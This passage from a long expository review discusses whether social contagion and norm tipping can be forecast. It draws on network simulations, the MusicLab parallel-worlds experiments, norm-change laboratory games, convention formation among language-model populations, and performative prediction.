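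Clustering increased the final share of adopters by at least five percentage points in at most 22 percent of the combinations of p₁ and p₂ that Wan and colleagues tried. This required p₂ to be nearly twice p₁, and studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. In most other cases, the behaviour spread at least as far on the random network or barely spread on either network. The conditions of Centola's experiment favoured clustering because people had few contacts and an email announcing a registration probably lost its influence quickly.

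The 22 percent is a share of the possible settings, and nobody knows how real behaviours are distributed among them. Dangerous behaviours, where hardly anyone acts after seeing just one other person do so, could well be concentrated in the settings where clustering helps.

### Telling simple from complex contagion in data

Data on past adoptions may not show whether a contagion is simple or complex. If people with several adopting contacts join much more often than repeated independent exposures would predict, that suggests a complex contagion, but a mixture of simple contagions can produce the same pattern.

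Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, simulated 256 people in two communities with few ties between them. At each step, each adopting contact had a 1 percent chance of converting a person in one community and a 4 percent chance in the other. Both contagions were simple, but a single curve fitted to everyone had the S-shape usually taken as a sign of reinforcement. This happened because people with one adopting contact tended to be in the slow community, where their chance of adopting was 1 percent, while people with ten tended to be in the fast one, where it was 34 percent. In the slow community, ten adopting contacts would raise the chance only to 10 percent.

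*Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can even produce an apparent threshold. In its example, each group's risk of new adoptions rises in proportion to its number of adopters, but some groups are much more receptive than others. By the paper's formula, the average risk per adopter in the pooled data is more than a hundred times higher in groups with seven adopters than in groups with five. This happens because the groups with seven adopters are mostly the receptive ones, even though nobody in the model has a threshold.

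The mistake would matter for a forecast because one convert in a previously untouched community is a warning of further spread if the contagion is simple, but will probably remain alone if it is complex with a strict threshold. Centola's experiment largely avoids the problem because random assignment prevented receptive people from ending up together. Records of real movements lack this safeguard.

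Tang and colleagues propose a test that hides some people's adoption records and checks whether one curve or a mixture of curves predicts them better. It gave the right answer in simulations where the communities were well separated. The test requires a map of the whole network and a record of who had adopted at each moment. The researchers have not yet identified such a mixture in real spreading data. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) offers another method based on topology. *Social Physics* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that both forms of spreading can occur at once, so there may not always be a single right answer.

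### What a forecaster would have to measure

Clustering is the easiest of these properties to summarise in one number, but that number can mislead. On the ring of 1,000 people, half of all pairs of a person's contacts know each other. Rewiring 20 of the 2,000 ties lowers that share only to about 49 percent, but under a strict threshold it shrinks the average cascade from all 1,000 people to about 100. The rewiring blocks the spread at a few narrow places that barely affect average clustering, so a forecaster needs to know the width of the bridges along the route.

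Early adoption can carry a cascade across those gaps, but only after a delay. Eckles and colleagues prove that, in large networks, rewiring η ties raises the spreading time to at least n/2 + η/(4q) steps if η is well below √n and early adoption happens only between immediate neighbours. The table applies this bound to the ring with 20 rewired ties, but the network is small, so the result is only a rough guide. The table also gives exact times for an intact ring where each person has ten contacts, starting from a row of adopters just long enough for adoption to spread.

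| Ring of 1,000 people | What the forecaster might get wrong | Steps until everyone adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Four contacts, threshold of two, 20 ties rewired | q is 10 percent | At least 550 |
| | q is 1 percent | At least 1,000 |
| | q is zero | Usually never |
| Ten contacts, no ties rewired, q is zero | Threshold is two | 125 |
| | Threshold is three | 166 |
| | Threshold is four | 249 |
| | Threshold is five | 496 |
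| | Threshold is six | Never |

When bridges have plenty of spare ties, assuming that people need three contacts to adopt when they need two makes the predicted arrival time only a third longer. When bridges have barely enough ties, the same one-contact error roughly doubles the predicted time or produces a forecast of no cascade when a slow one would occur.

The rate of early adoption, q, is probably the hardest to measure, because it can be tiny and still decide the outcome. In the fully rewired network of 1,000 people, full adoption takes about 500 steps at the break-even rate of 0.74 percent. A forecaster who observed 1,000 cases of someone spending one step with exactly one adopting contact would expect about seven adoptions, but could easily see anything from 3 to 13. If arrival time is inversely proportional to q, as the theory roughly implies, the resulting forecasts would range from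 about 280 steps to over 1,200. This range also assumes that the forecaster can see every tie. If some of those people had a second adopting contact whom the forecaster missed, the estimate of q would be too high and the predicted date too early.

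## Experiments that run the same market many times

Whitney could run his simulated networks thousands of times and count how often a cascade took off, but nobody can rerun a real event. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged it, or its later success may have owed a lot to luck, and sales figures cannot settle which. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes a hypothetical test that would settle the question by returning to the day of publication, rerunning history several times, and counting how often the book became a hit.

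A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacked information that better data would supply, or because the outcome was inherently unpredictable. It is impossible to tell which from a single run of history. Measuring inherent unpredictability requires several parallel "worlds" that start out the same and cannot affect one another.

### The MusicLab experiments

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built such worlds on a website called MusicLab. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly young Americans. Visitors chose which songs to play, rated each one they played from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

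The researchers randomly sent a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went to one of eight influence worlds, where a number beside each song showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded it. All songs started with zero downloads, and visitors did not know that other worlds existed. Each influence world received about 700 people and the independent condition about 1,400. A song's share of downloads in the independent condition measures its appeal, meaning how much these visitors liked it when they could not see what others had chosen.

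They did this twice. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Salganik and Watts report that visitors to the influence worlds had about a 20 percent chance of playing the current favourite in experiment 1 and almost 50 percent in experiment 2.

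Some of that increase probably comes from people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of a list, rather than from social influence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the MusicLab data and found a strong preference for the top positions even when the order was random. Experiment 2 therefore shows the combined effect of popularity and prominence, as do bestseller lists and trending pages.

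### Inequality and unpredictability

The first outcome was inequality between songs, which the researchers measured with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

Here mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads in a world and S is the number of songs. G is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if a single song gets all the downloads. In experiment 1, G was 0.24 in the independent condition and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the influence worlds. In experiment 2, the corresponding values were 0.19 and between 0.45 and 0.56, so every influence world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1.

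Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds:

uᵢ = the average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

If a song has 2 percent of downloads in one world and 6 percent in another, that pair of worlds contributes a difference of four percentage points. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ over all 48 songs.

U would not be zero even without social influence, because small groups differ by chance. With roughly 800 downloads spread over 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1 percent, and chance alone would make a typical song's share differ by about half a percentage point between two groups. To get a baseline, the researchers randomly split the independent visitors into halves, each about the size of an influence world, and compared them. They repeated this 1,000 times.

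In both experiments, U was significantly higher in the influence worlds than in the baseline. Salganik and colleagues plotted U without printing its values, but Salganik and Watts put the rise from experiment 1 to experiment 2 at about 50 percent. That rise narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06), so the evidence that stronger influence adds more unpredictability is weaker than the evidence that influence adds any.

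The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market shares varied most for the most appealing songs, which made failures easier to predict than hits.

Some aggregate results were quite predictable, though. The Gini coefficient stayed within a fairly narrow range in all eight worlds of experiment 2, so someone who had seen a few worlds could have forecast how concentrated the next would be. Averaging over worlds also removed much of the luck. A song's average rank across the eight worlds of experiment 1 correlated at 0.93 with its average rank in experiment 2. A forecaster can therefore know a lot about the range of possible histories and still be unsure which one will happen.

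Salganik and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this unpredictability inherent on the grounds that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. The worlds had similar populations but contained different individuals, who arrived in a different order, so someone who knew every visitor's taste and time of arrival could presumably have predicted more. No real forecaster has that information in advance, so the distinction matters little in practice.

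### A different crowd

Young Americans might be unusually keen to follow one another, so for their 2009 paper Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people, whom they recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated study. These people were older, more often male and more international than the earlier participants. They played about twice as many songs each and liked them less.

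Visible download counts again increased both inequality and unpredictability. Unpredictability seems to have been lower than in experiment 2, perhaps because people who sample more songs are less likely to miss a good one. But this version had only two influence worlds, so its estimate of unpredictability is based on a single pair and is much rougher.

Different songs did well, however. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of experiment 2's eight influence worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds.

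Salganik and Watts then tested how well someone could forecast market shares. The simplest forecast gives every song an equal share. For the influence worlds of experiment 2, its errors across the 48 songs added up to 0.77, out of a maximum of 2. Using each song's share in the independent condition instead lowered the total error by 16 percent, to 0.65. In the new experiment, the same method lowered the error by 38 percent.

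Results from an influence world with the other crowd improved forecasts for experiment 2 by only 2 percent and made forecasts for the new experiment 3 percent worse. This weakens the case for predicting a movement's success from its success in another country, because the earlier result reflects both local tastes and local luck.

This test probably understates what a good forecaster could do. It used the independent shares unchanged as the forecast, but influence is known to widen the gaps between songs, so a forecast that allowed for this might have done better. It also required predicting all 48 shares at once, while most people would just want to know which songs will be hits. Salganik and Watts call the results suggestive.

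### Which party adopts which issue

The design used for songs also works for political opinions. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues that might become controversial. They ran two experiments, each with two independent worlds and eight influence worlds. In the influence worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far.

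In the first experiment, an ordinary survey, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue in the independent worlds. In the influence worlds they often split sharply, but not in a consistent direction. On 13 issues, Democrats were the more supportive party in at least one world and Republicans in at least one other. In two worlds, for example, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, while in two others the positions were reversed. The chance that the parties had switched sides on an issue between any two influence worlds was 49 percent.

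In worlds of about 230 people, the gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the independent worlds was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation that the paper reports as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

The second experiment turned the survey into a game with a $100 prize for predicting which party was more likely to agree. Participants also had to choose an explanation for their party's position before giving their own opinion. Social influence weakened, apparently because the extra tasks made people think about the issue itself. Macy and colleagues had expected the prize to strengthen that influence. The correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, and the correlation with the independent worlds rose to 0.69.

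Hashemi and colleagues found a similar contrast in MusicLab. In experiment 1, the choices of the first 30 visitors to a world had a correlation of 0.32 with later market shares, compared with 0.74 for the songs' appeal. In experiment 2, where popularity was more prominent, the correlation was 0.72 for the first 30 visitors' choices and 0.56 for appeal. If visitors arrived at a steady rate, the first 30 arrived within about the first four days of an 83-day run.

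When social influence is weak, a forecaster should look mainly at what people want, and when it is strong, at what the first movers do. A forecast based on first movers can only be made once the process has begun, which limits its lead time.

### Do early accidents correct themselves?

An early accident matters much less if its effect wears off, which van de Rijt (2019) argues is what usually happens in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Suppose that only 15 percent of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but 95 percent of early choosers happen to pick A. If the next people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, about 55 percent of them will choose A. A still gets a majority, but its lead shrinks, so later people feel less pressure to choose it. A can keep its lead only if people choose it at least as often as those before them did.

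He tested this on MusicLab by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. Popularity matched appeal more closely in the later half in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. In experiment 1, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.79 for samples of the same size from the independent condition, so the correction was nearly complete. In experiment 2, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent samples, so the correction was incomplete.

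The one exception was in experiment 2. Even with strong social influence, the same song came first in seven of the eight worlds, but in the eighth it lost to a song that was not especially popular elsewhere. Van de Rijt accepts that market shares varied unpredictably between worlds, but disputes that social influence often makes a worse option beat a better one in the long run.

He also ran a new experiment, in which 5,068 people made up to seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, songs and election candidates. He gave the less appealing option in each pair a false lead of about 93 percent to 7. The first 100 people chose it about half the time, and later people chose it less often. By the end, most participants had chosen the better option in all seven pairs. (An earlier MusicLab experiment, in 2008, had also used false download counts.)

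That is strong evidence for self-correction when people can see both options and lose nothing by disagreeing with the majority. But van de Rijt also ran a version where people saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded that choice automatically. In this version, the worse option kept its lead in two of the seven pairs. The rule is artificial, but people often fail to choose something because nobody they know has it.

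Macy and colleagues also checked for self-correction, by comparing the first, middle and last thirds of their participants, and found none. This is probably because they showed only which party was ahead, not by how much. In MusicLab, every download of an unpopular song raised its count a little, but when people see only which side is ahead, a few dissenters don't change what the next person sees unless they reverse the majority.

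In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) express this as a measurable condition. Let d be the gap between how often people choose the better and the worse option when the two are equally popular. Let M be the increase in the chance that people choose an option when it moves from just behind to just ahead. If M is greater than d, the worse option can keep an accidental lead indefinitely.

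For example, suppose 60 percent of people choose the better option when the two are equally popular and 40 percent choose the worse one, so d is 0.2. If M is 0.3, a slight lead raises the worse option's share of new choices to 55 percent, so the lead can last. If M is 0.1, the share rises only to 45 percent, and a narrow lead disappears. Gelastopoulos, van de Rijt and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with parallel worlds and found that this condition correctly predicted most cases of lasting error. In principle, a forecaster could measure M and d before a real choice begins. The measurements would show whether the worse option could keep a chance lead, but not whether it will gain one.

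Self-correction may also depend on who is choosing. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the MusicLab design with 13 language models, using a separate population of simulated listeners for each model. Visible counts made the results less predictable for every model, and the populations did not reliably correct themselves. The models were given lyrics instead of music, so the comparison with people is rough.

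### Small worlds and brief influence

A world of 700 people is tiny, and the median visitor to MusicLab played one song and downloaded none. Salganik and colleagues argue that more participants would have changed little, because both inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures use cumulative downloads, which change more slowly as they add up, whatever the latest visitors do. Van de Rijt's comparison of the two halves shows that choices were still changing.

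The groups' small size does not account for the main result, since the independent groups used for comparison were equally small. But it is unclear how much unpredictability would remain among millions of people. The effects of early accidents might fade as more people join, or they might last because later members copy the choices of the first few hundred.

Influence in MusicLab was also one-way and brief. Visitors saw a number, made their choices and left, without being able to discuss the songs on the site or reconsider after seeing what later visitors did. No critics or advertisers took part. Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be far stronger in real markets, which would make those markets less predictable. Advertising that builds on early success would probably have that effect, but news that reaches everyone at once could instead push all the worlds towards the same result.

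A song is also just as enjoyable if nobody else downloads it, whereas a strike or a treaty may be worthless without enough participants. Van de Rijt's examples of cases where a bad outcome could persist include bank runs, technologies that become more useful as they spread, and penalties for dissent. Early accidents may therefore matter more for protests and coalitions than they did in MusicLab.

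### Knowing the winner and knowing the date

MusicLab shows that the winning item cannot be fully known in advance, but it does not measure when a threshold is crossed. The researchers' recruitment determined how fast people arrived, and the two original experiments ended after 69 and 83 days. Every world was bound to have some winning songs, and the published comparisons cover songs' final shares, not the dates they took off.

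Uncertainty about which song will win need not imply uncertainty about when it will take off. Eight different songs could take off in eight parallel worlds at almost the same moment, or the same song could take off in all of them weeks apart. Researchers could measure this variation in timing by fixing a definition of take-off, such as the first time a song receives a fifth of the latest 100 downloads, and comparing how many visitors each world needed to reach it. For the messaging app whose users have begun to leave, MusicLab is evidence about how hard it is to predict which app will replace it, but not about whether half the users will be gone by 1 June.

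## Experiments that tip a group from one norm to another

Every song in MusicLab began with zero downloads, so none had to displace an established favourite. An established norm, by contrast, already has everyone's support, and the first people to abandon it are usually worse off for doing so. Several research teams have set up small societies with a settled norm, created pressure against it, and recorded whether people abandoned it. Their results include the best evidence that tipping is predictable.

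### A planted minority

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Software repeatedly paired group members at random, showed both the same photograph of a face, and had each type a name for it. Both players earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players did not know their partner's identity or the size of the group, and they earned nothing extra for agreement across the group. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

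Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and never stopped. The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one committed minority below 25 percent and one at or above it. In one pair, the larger minority had just one more confederate than the smaller. All five smaller minorities failed, including one of 21 percent, and on average 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities, of 25 to 31 percent, succeeded, winning over between 72 and 100 percent of the other players.

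This is a small sample. The critical mass for this game seems to lie between 21 and 25 percent, but the researchers tested nothing in that range.

### Why the critical mass was about a quarter

Centola and colleagues had predicted the result with a simple model. Each simulated person remembers the names heard in the last M conversations and uses whichever was more common. With M set to 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of the real players' choices.

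Suppose the committed minority is a share C of the group, and a share q of everyone else currently uses the new name. The share of conversations in which people hear the new name is then

x = C + (1 − C) · q

A person's memory is like 12 tosses of a coin that lands on the new name with probability x, and q is the chance that the new name wins the majority. If ties are settled at random, the equations have a stable solution at C = 20 percent, with q at about 2 percent. A few people happen to meet several confederates in a short time, switch, and later switch back. At C = 24 percent, q settles at about 7 percent. Above roughly 24.2 percent, there is no low stable solution, and each group of temporary converts produces a larger one until everyone has switched. Centola and colleagues found the same 24.2 percent in simulations of populations from 1,000 to 100,000.

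The 25 percent threshold assumes that people remember about 12 past conversations. If they remember four, the critical mass is about 11 percent, and if they remember 100, it is about 40 percent. If people value the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10 percent is enough. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 percent threshold to be universal.

Population size matters less. In groups of fewer than 1,000, chance makes the boundary between success and failure less sharp, and very small groups allow only certain percentages. A group of 20, for example, can have four confederates (20 percent) or five (25 percent), but no share in between.

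Knowing the critical mass is not enough to predict when a group will tip. In simulations with 1,000 people, minorities of 25 to 30 percent did not always convert everyone within 45 rounds, the average length of the real experiments, but nearly all did within 100. Just above the critical mass, each batch of converts is barely larger than the last, so change can be slow for a long time before it speeds up.

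### A norm that becomes harmful

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let a good norm gradually turn bad and watched whether anyone would abandon it. They planted no confederates. The 1,020 participants, all students in San Diego, formed 54 societies, most with 20 members.

In each of 31 periods, the computer paired people at random and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned 30 points for blue and 20 for green, so blue became the norm. From the second period on, each person who still preferred blue had a 10 percent chance per period of coming to prefer green, which reversed their payoffs. All participants knew this rule. The expected share who preferred green passed half by period 8 and reached about 96 percent by period 31.

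When two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 points for every other person in the society who had chosen the opposite colour. A lone green player among 19 blue ones therefore lost 76 points by choosing a colour worth only 10 points more.

The tipping point follows from these payoffs. Let b be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour, p the maximum penalty, and x the share of others choosing green. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − x and then pays p(1 − x), for an expected cost of p(1 − x)². Choosing blue has an expected cost of px². For someone who prefers green, the two choices are equally good when b = p(1 − 2x), or

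x = 0.5 − 0.5 · b/p

With b = 10 and p = 76, the tipping point is 43 percent. Raising b to 30 lowers it to 30 percent.

Someone has to go first, and people differ in how much they think their example will matter. Andreoni and colleagues write γ for the number of periods by which a person expects their own switch to bring change forward. That person's threshold is

f = 0.5 − 0.5 · (1 + γ) · b/p

and someone with a threshold of zero or less will switch alone. When the tipping point is 43 percent, that takes a γ of at least 6.6, which hardly anyone should have. When it is 30 percent, a γ of about 1.5 is enough. In simulations with plausible values of γ, societies almost always abandoned blue if the tipping point was below 35 percent and almost never did if it was much higher.

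### How well the model predicted tipping

Andreoni and colleagues ran six societies under each of nine sets of rules.

| Change to the rules | Tipping point | Societies that abandoned blue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Penalty cut by three quarters | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty for each other | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
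| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback on everyone's choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows (96 percent), the same figure as in the 2021 journal version. Since 12 of the 24 tipped, predicting the same outcome every time would have been right in only half. The model also did well when Andreoni and colleagues estimated its parameters from half of these conditions and predicted the rest. It matched the result for every group in Centola's experiment too, but only after the results were known.

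This is the strongest evidence that social tipping can be predicted, but the test was fairly easy in one respect. The researchers set tipping points of 23, 30 and 43 percent, all some distance from the predicted cut-off of 35 percent. With Granovetter's model, one could also tell apart two crowds that were both far from the critical value. A harder test would use many societies with tipping points of 34 to 36 percent.

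The 96 percent also excludes the other 30 societies. All of them had a tipping point of 43 percent, so a forecaster who looked only at the payoffs would have expected none to change, but 16 did. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to a rise in γ. They had expected the poll and public information to help more than small groups or fast feedback, but they estimated the increases, 345 percent for the poll and 258 percent for public information, from the results. A forecast based on accurate payoffs can therefore be wrong because of people's expectations.

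### What helped groups leave the harmful norm

Larger rewards and smaller penalties worked best for bringing about change, but when people controlled the penalties, they raised them over time. Five of the six societies stayed with blue. Even people who preferred green punished others for choosing it while they still chose blue themselves, apparently because they feared losses during a messy transition.

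The poll worked by showing people that others wanted change too. It was anonymous and free, yet people who preferred green voted for it only 67 percent of the time. In one society, over 75 percent of members preferred green but only 35 percent voted for it, and the norm survived. People can therefore hide their preferences, as Kuran described, even when they face no threat of punishment for answering honestly, because those who expect change to fail may prefer that nobody tries. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU summary by the same three economists, reports that ten of the 12 societies with a poll or public information changed, while the working paper reports nine.

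Prizes for early adopters produced plenty of leaders, but in half the societies too few people followed them. Immediate feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, presumably because would-be leaders quickly saw that everyone else was still choosing blue.

### Predicting the round is harder

An earlier draft by the same team, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), reports when tipping occurred. All six societies with the larger reward for green tipped, so a forecast that they would tip was right every time. They reached the tipping point in periods 7, 9, 10, 14, 20 and 20.

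The draft used a different model, which predicted a switch in period 19 when it accounted for the participants' measured risk aversion. That prediction was off by 6.3 periods on average. When the model instead assumed that people were neutral towards risk, it predicted period 6, and the average error rose to 7.3. Guessing period 16, the middle of the run, would have given an average error of 5.3. Six societies are too few to establish which forecast is best, but neither version of the model predicted the timing better than that guess.

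The societies had identical rules and drew their members from the same pool of students. They differed in who took part, when each person's preference happened to change, and whether several people happened to take a risk at the same moment. Andreoni and colleagues thought the coincidence of several people taking a risk together was important, since an isolated attempt usually failed. A forecaster outside the laboratory would probably face at least as much such variation.

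With the smaller penalty, the model predicted a switch in period 8, but five societies switched later and one never did. Change was much easier to time with the poll. The model predicted it in period 14, when the poll took place, and most of the societies that changed did so then or shortly afterwards. The poll gave people a date on which to act together. Forecasters may therefore time change better when a vote, a deadline or a public announcement can do the same, although even with the poll one society kept the old norm and two others were divided for a while.

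### What the experimenters knew

These predictions relied on information that an outside forecaster rarely has:

- The experimenters set the value of each choice and the price of nonconformity in points. A forecaster studying, say, a workplace norm would have to guess how people weigh an insult or a lost promotion against their own convictions.
- They knew how fast preferences would change, and told the participants. Outside the laboratory, people often misjudge what others want.
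- Each society had a fixed membership, two options, random meetings and a known end date. Real groups gain and lose members, and a third option can appear.
- No scandal, new law or rival campaign could interrupt the experiment.
- They could estimate γ from groups playing almost the same game. There may be no comparable earlier case for a real movement.
- In Centola's experiment, the researchers also knew the exact size of the committed minority and that its members would never give up.

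Forecasters can estimate some of this by surveying how many people want change and how many believe that others do, and by looking for changes in the penalties for dissent. That might be enough to show that a norm is fragile, but estimating the tipping point to within a few percentage points would be much harder.

### Identity and varied preferences

The colours in Andreoni's experiment meant nothing outside the laboratory, and almost everyone came to prefer the same one. With real norms, people often want different things, and giving up a norm can feel like joining the other side.

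Suppose some people in Andreoni's baseline society permanently preferred blue. By the same calculation as before, they would choose green only once more than about 57 percent of the others had done so. If nine of the 20 members had this preference, the other 11 could switch and the nine would follow, because each of them would see 11 of 19 others, or 58 percent, choosing green. If ten had it, the change would stop halfway and the society would stay split, with the two groups paying penalties whenever they met.

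Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, warn that models in which everyone has the same preferences make tipping look too easy. They cite research by Efferson, Vogt and Fehr showing that varied preferences can limit the abandonment of harmful traditions. In Berger and colleagues' own threshold model, the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash. Tipping is more likely when adoption requires little sacrifice and many people dislike being better off than others.

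Differences between people can also help a cascade, as they did in Watts's model. In Andreoni's simulations, change was more likely when people differed more in γ. The effect depends on how people differ. If they all want change but some are more willing to go first, those people can start the cascade. If they want different outcomes, the cascade may stop because too few people are willing to follow.

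Group identity can prevent tipping even when the payoffs favour a new norm. Ehret and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran a coordination game around the 2020 American elections. Some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan images, with the same payoffs. After the researchers changed the incentives to favour a new norm, the groups with neutral labels moved to it quickly, while those with partisan images remained in costly disagreement. Someone forecasting from the payoffs alone would have expected both kinds of group to behave alike.

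### Conventions among language models

Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the 2018 experiment, later helped run a similar game with language models, described in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The researchers paired copies of the same model at random and had each pick a letter. Both copies gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each prompt included the copy's last few games but did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 nevertheless settled on a shared letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

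When the choice was between Q and M, a single copy of a model with no history showed no significant preference. But populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agreed on M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 did so in 36, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26. The bias came from how the models reacted to their histories. After one sequence of two failed games, a copy of Llama 3.1 chose M 85 percent of the time. After the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this accumulated as the copies played one another, so testing one copy at the start would not have revealed which letter would win.

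Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added copies that always played the other. The table gives the smallest committed minority that overturned each convention.

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
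| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed copies, while Llama 2 gave up M only when two thirds of the population was committed to Q. Three of the four language models remembered five games, which in Centola's model implies a critical mass of about 17 percent whichever letter is in use. Of these three, perhaps only Claude came very close to that. Llama 3 had a shorter memory, a larger population and only three runs per experiment instead of ten, so its results are harder to compare with the others. All four models are now old, and their results probably don't apply to newer ones.

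The method may be more useful to a forecaster than the numbers, because anyone with the same model and prompt can easily simulate the event many times and count the outcomes. With the letters Q and M, 40 simulations would support a nearly certain forecast for Llama 3 and a forecast of about 65 percent for Claude. But the simulation has to match the real case closely. When Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3 the letters F and J instead, F won only 24 of 40 runs.

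For every model except Llama 3, the critical masses are based on whether a convention flipped within 30 rounds. Recording the round of each flip would also show how much the timing varies between runs that differ only by chance, with every participant a copy of the same model.

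## Forecasts that change what they predict

The anonymous poll in Andreoni's experiment got most societies to drop a harmful norm because it changed what people expected of one another. A published forecast can also change these expectations. Someone deciding whether to join a strike wants to know how many others will, so a turnout forecast they trust influences their decision and therefore the turnout itself.

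Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. Traffic predictions have the same problem, since drivers who hear that a road will be quiet switch to it and fill it up.

### Two groups of 100 people

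Let f be the turnout that a forecaster publishes. The response curve R(f) gives the turnout that follows once everyone has read and believed the forecast. A published forecast is accurate only at a fixed point, where R(f) = f. A private forecast, which the people concerned never see, only has to match what they will do given what they already expect.

Suppose 100 employees are considering a walkout. Twenty will join regardless, 60 will join if they expect at least 50 people to take part, and 20 never will. Now suppose 100 residents of a seaside town are considering a beach clean-up. Twenty will always go and 20 never will, but the other 60 would rather leave the work to others, so they will go only if they expect fewer than 50 people to take part.

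| Published forecast | Turnout at the walkout | Turnout at the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 49 | 20 | 80 |
| 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 |

In the walkout example, forecasts of 20 and 80 both come true, while a forecast of 50 leads to a walkout of 80. The curve is Granovetter's F with expected participation in place of observed participation, and its fixed points are the levels at which riots in his model stop growing. If employees could only watch one another, the walkout would stay at 20 unless another 30 people walked out first. A forecast of 80, if employees believe it, can bring the walkout to 80 without those 30 people going first.

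This makes it hard to judge a forecaster by results. A published forecast of either 20 or 80 would have come true, even if the forecaster knew nothing about the employees except that they would believe it.

Suppose 80 residents will turn out for a clean-up if the published forecast is below 50, and 20 will if it is 50 or higher. No published forecast of turnout can then be right. A forecaster who knew how every resident would respond could still predict turnout accurately, but only by keeping the forecast private.

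### When an accurate public forecast exists

Two works answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog. They showed that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

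The proof is short when the forecast is a single number, such as turnout expressed as a share between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 0, actual turnout can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, it can't be higher. The gap R(f) − f is therefore at least zero when f = 0 and at most zero when f = 1, so if it is continuous, it must equal zero for some forecast. Simon's version uses a square and its diagonal. A line drawn within the square from the left side to the right side, without lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal.

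The clean-up breaks the assumption of continuity because turnout drops from 80 to 20 at a forecast of 50, skipping over the diagonal. The walkout's curve also jumps, yet it has two fixed points. Continuity guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but one can exist without it. If a higher forecast never lowers turnout, the curve has at least one fixed point, however many jumps it has. An accurate public forecast can therefore be impossible only if some people hold back when they expect others to act.

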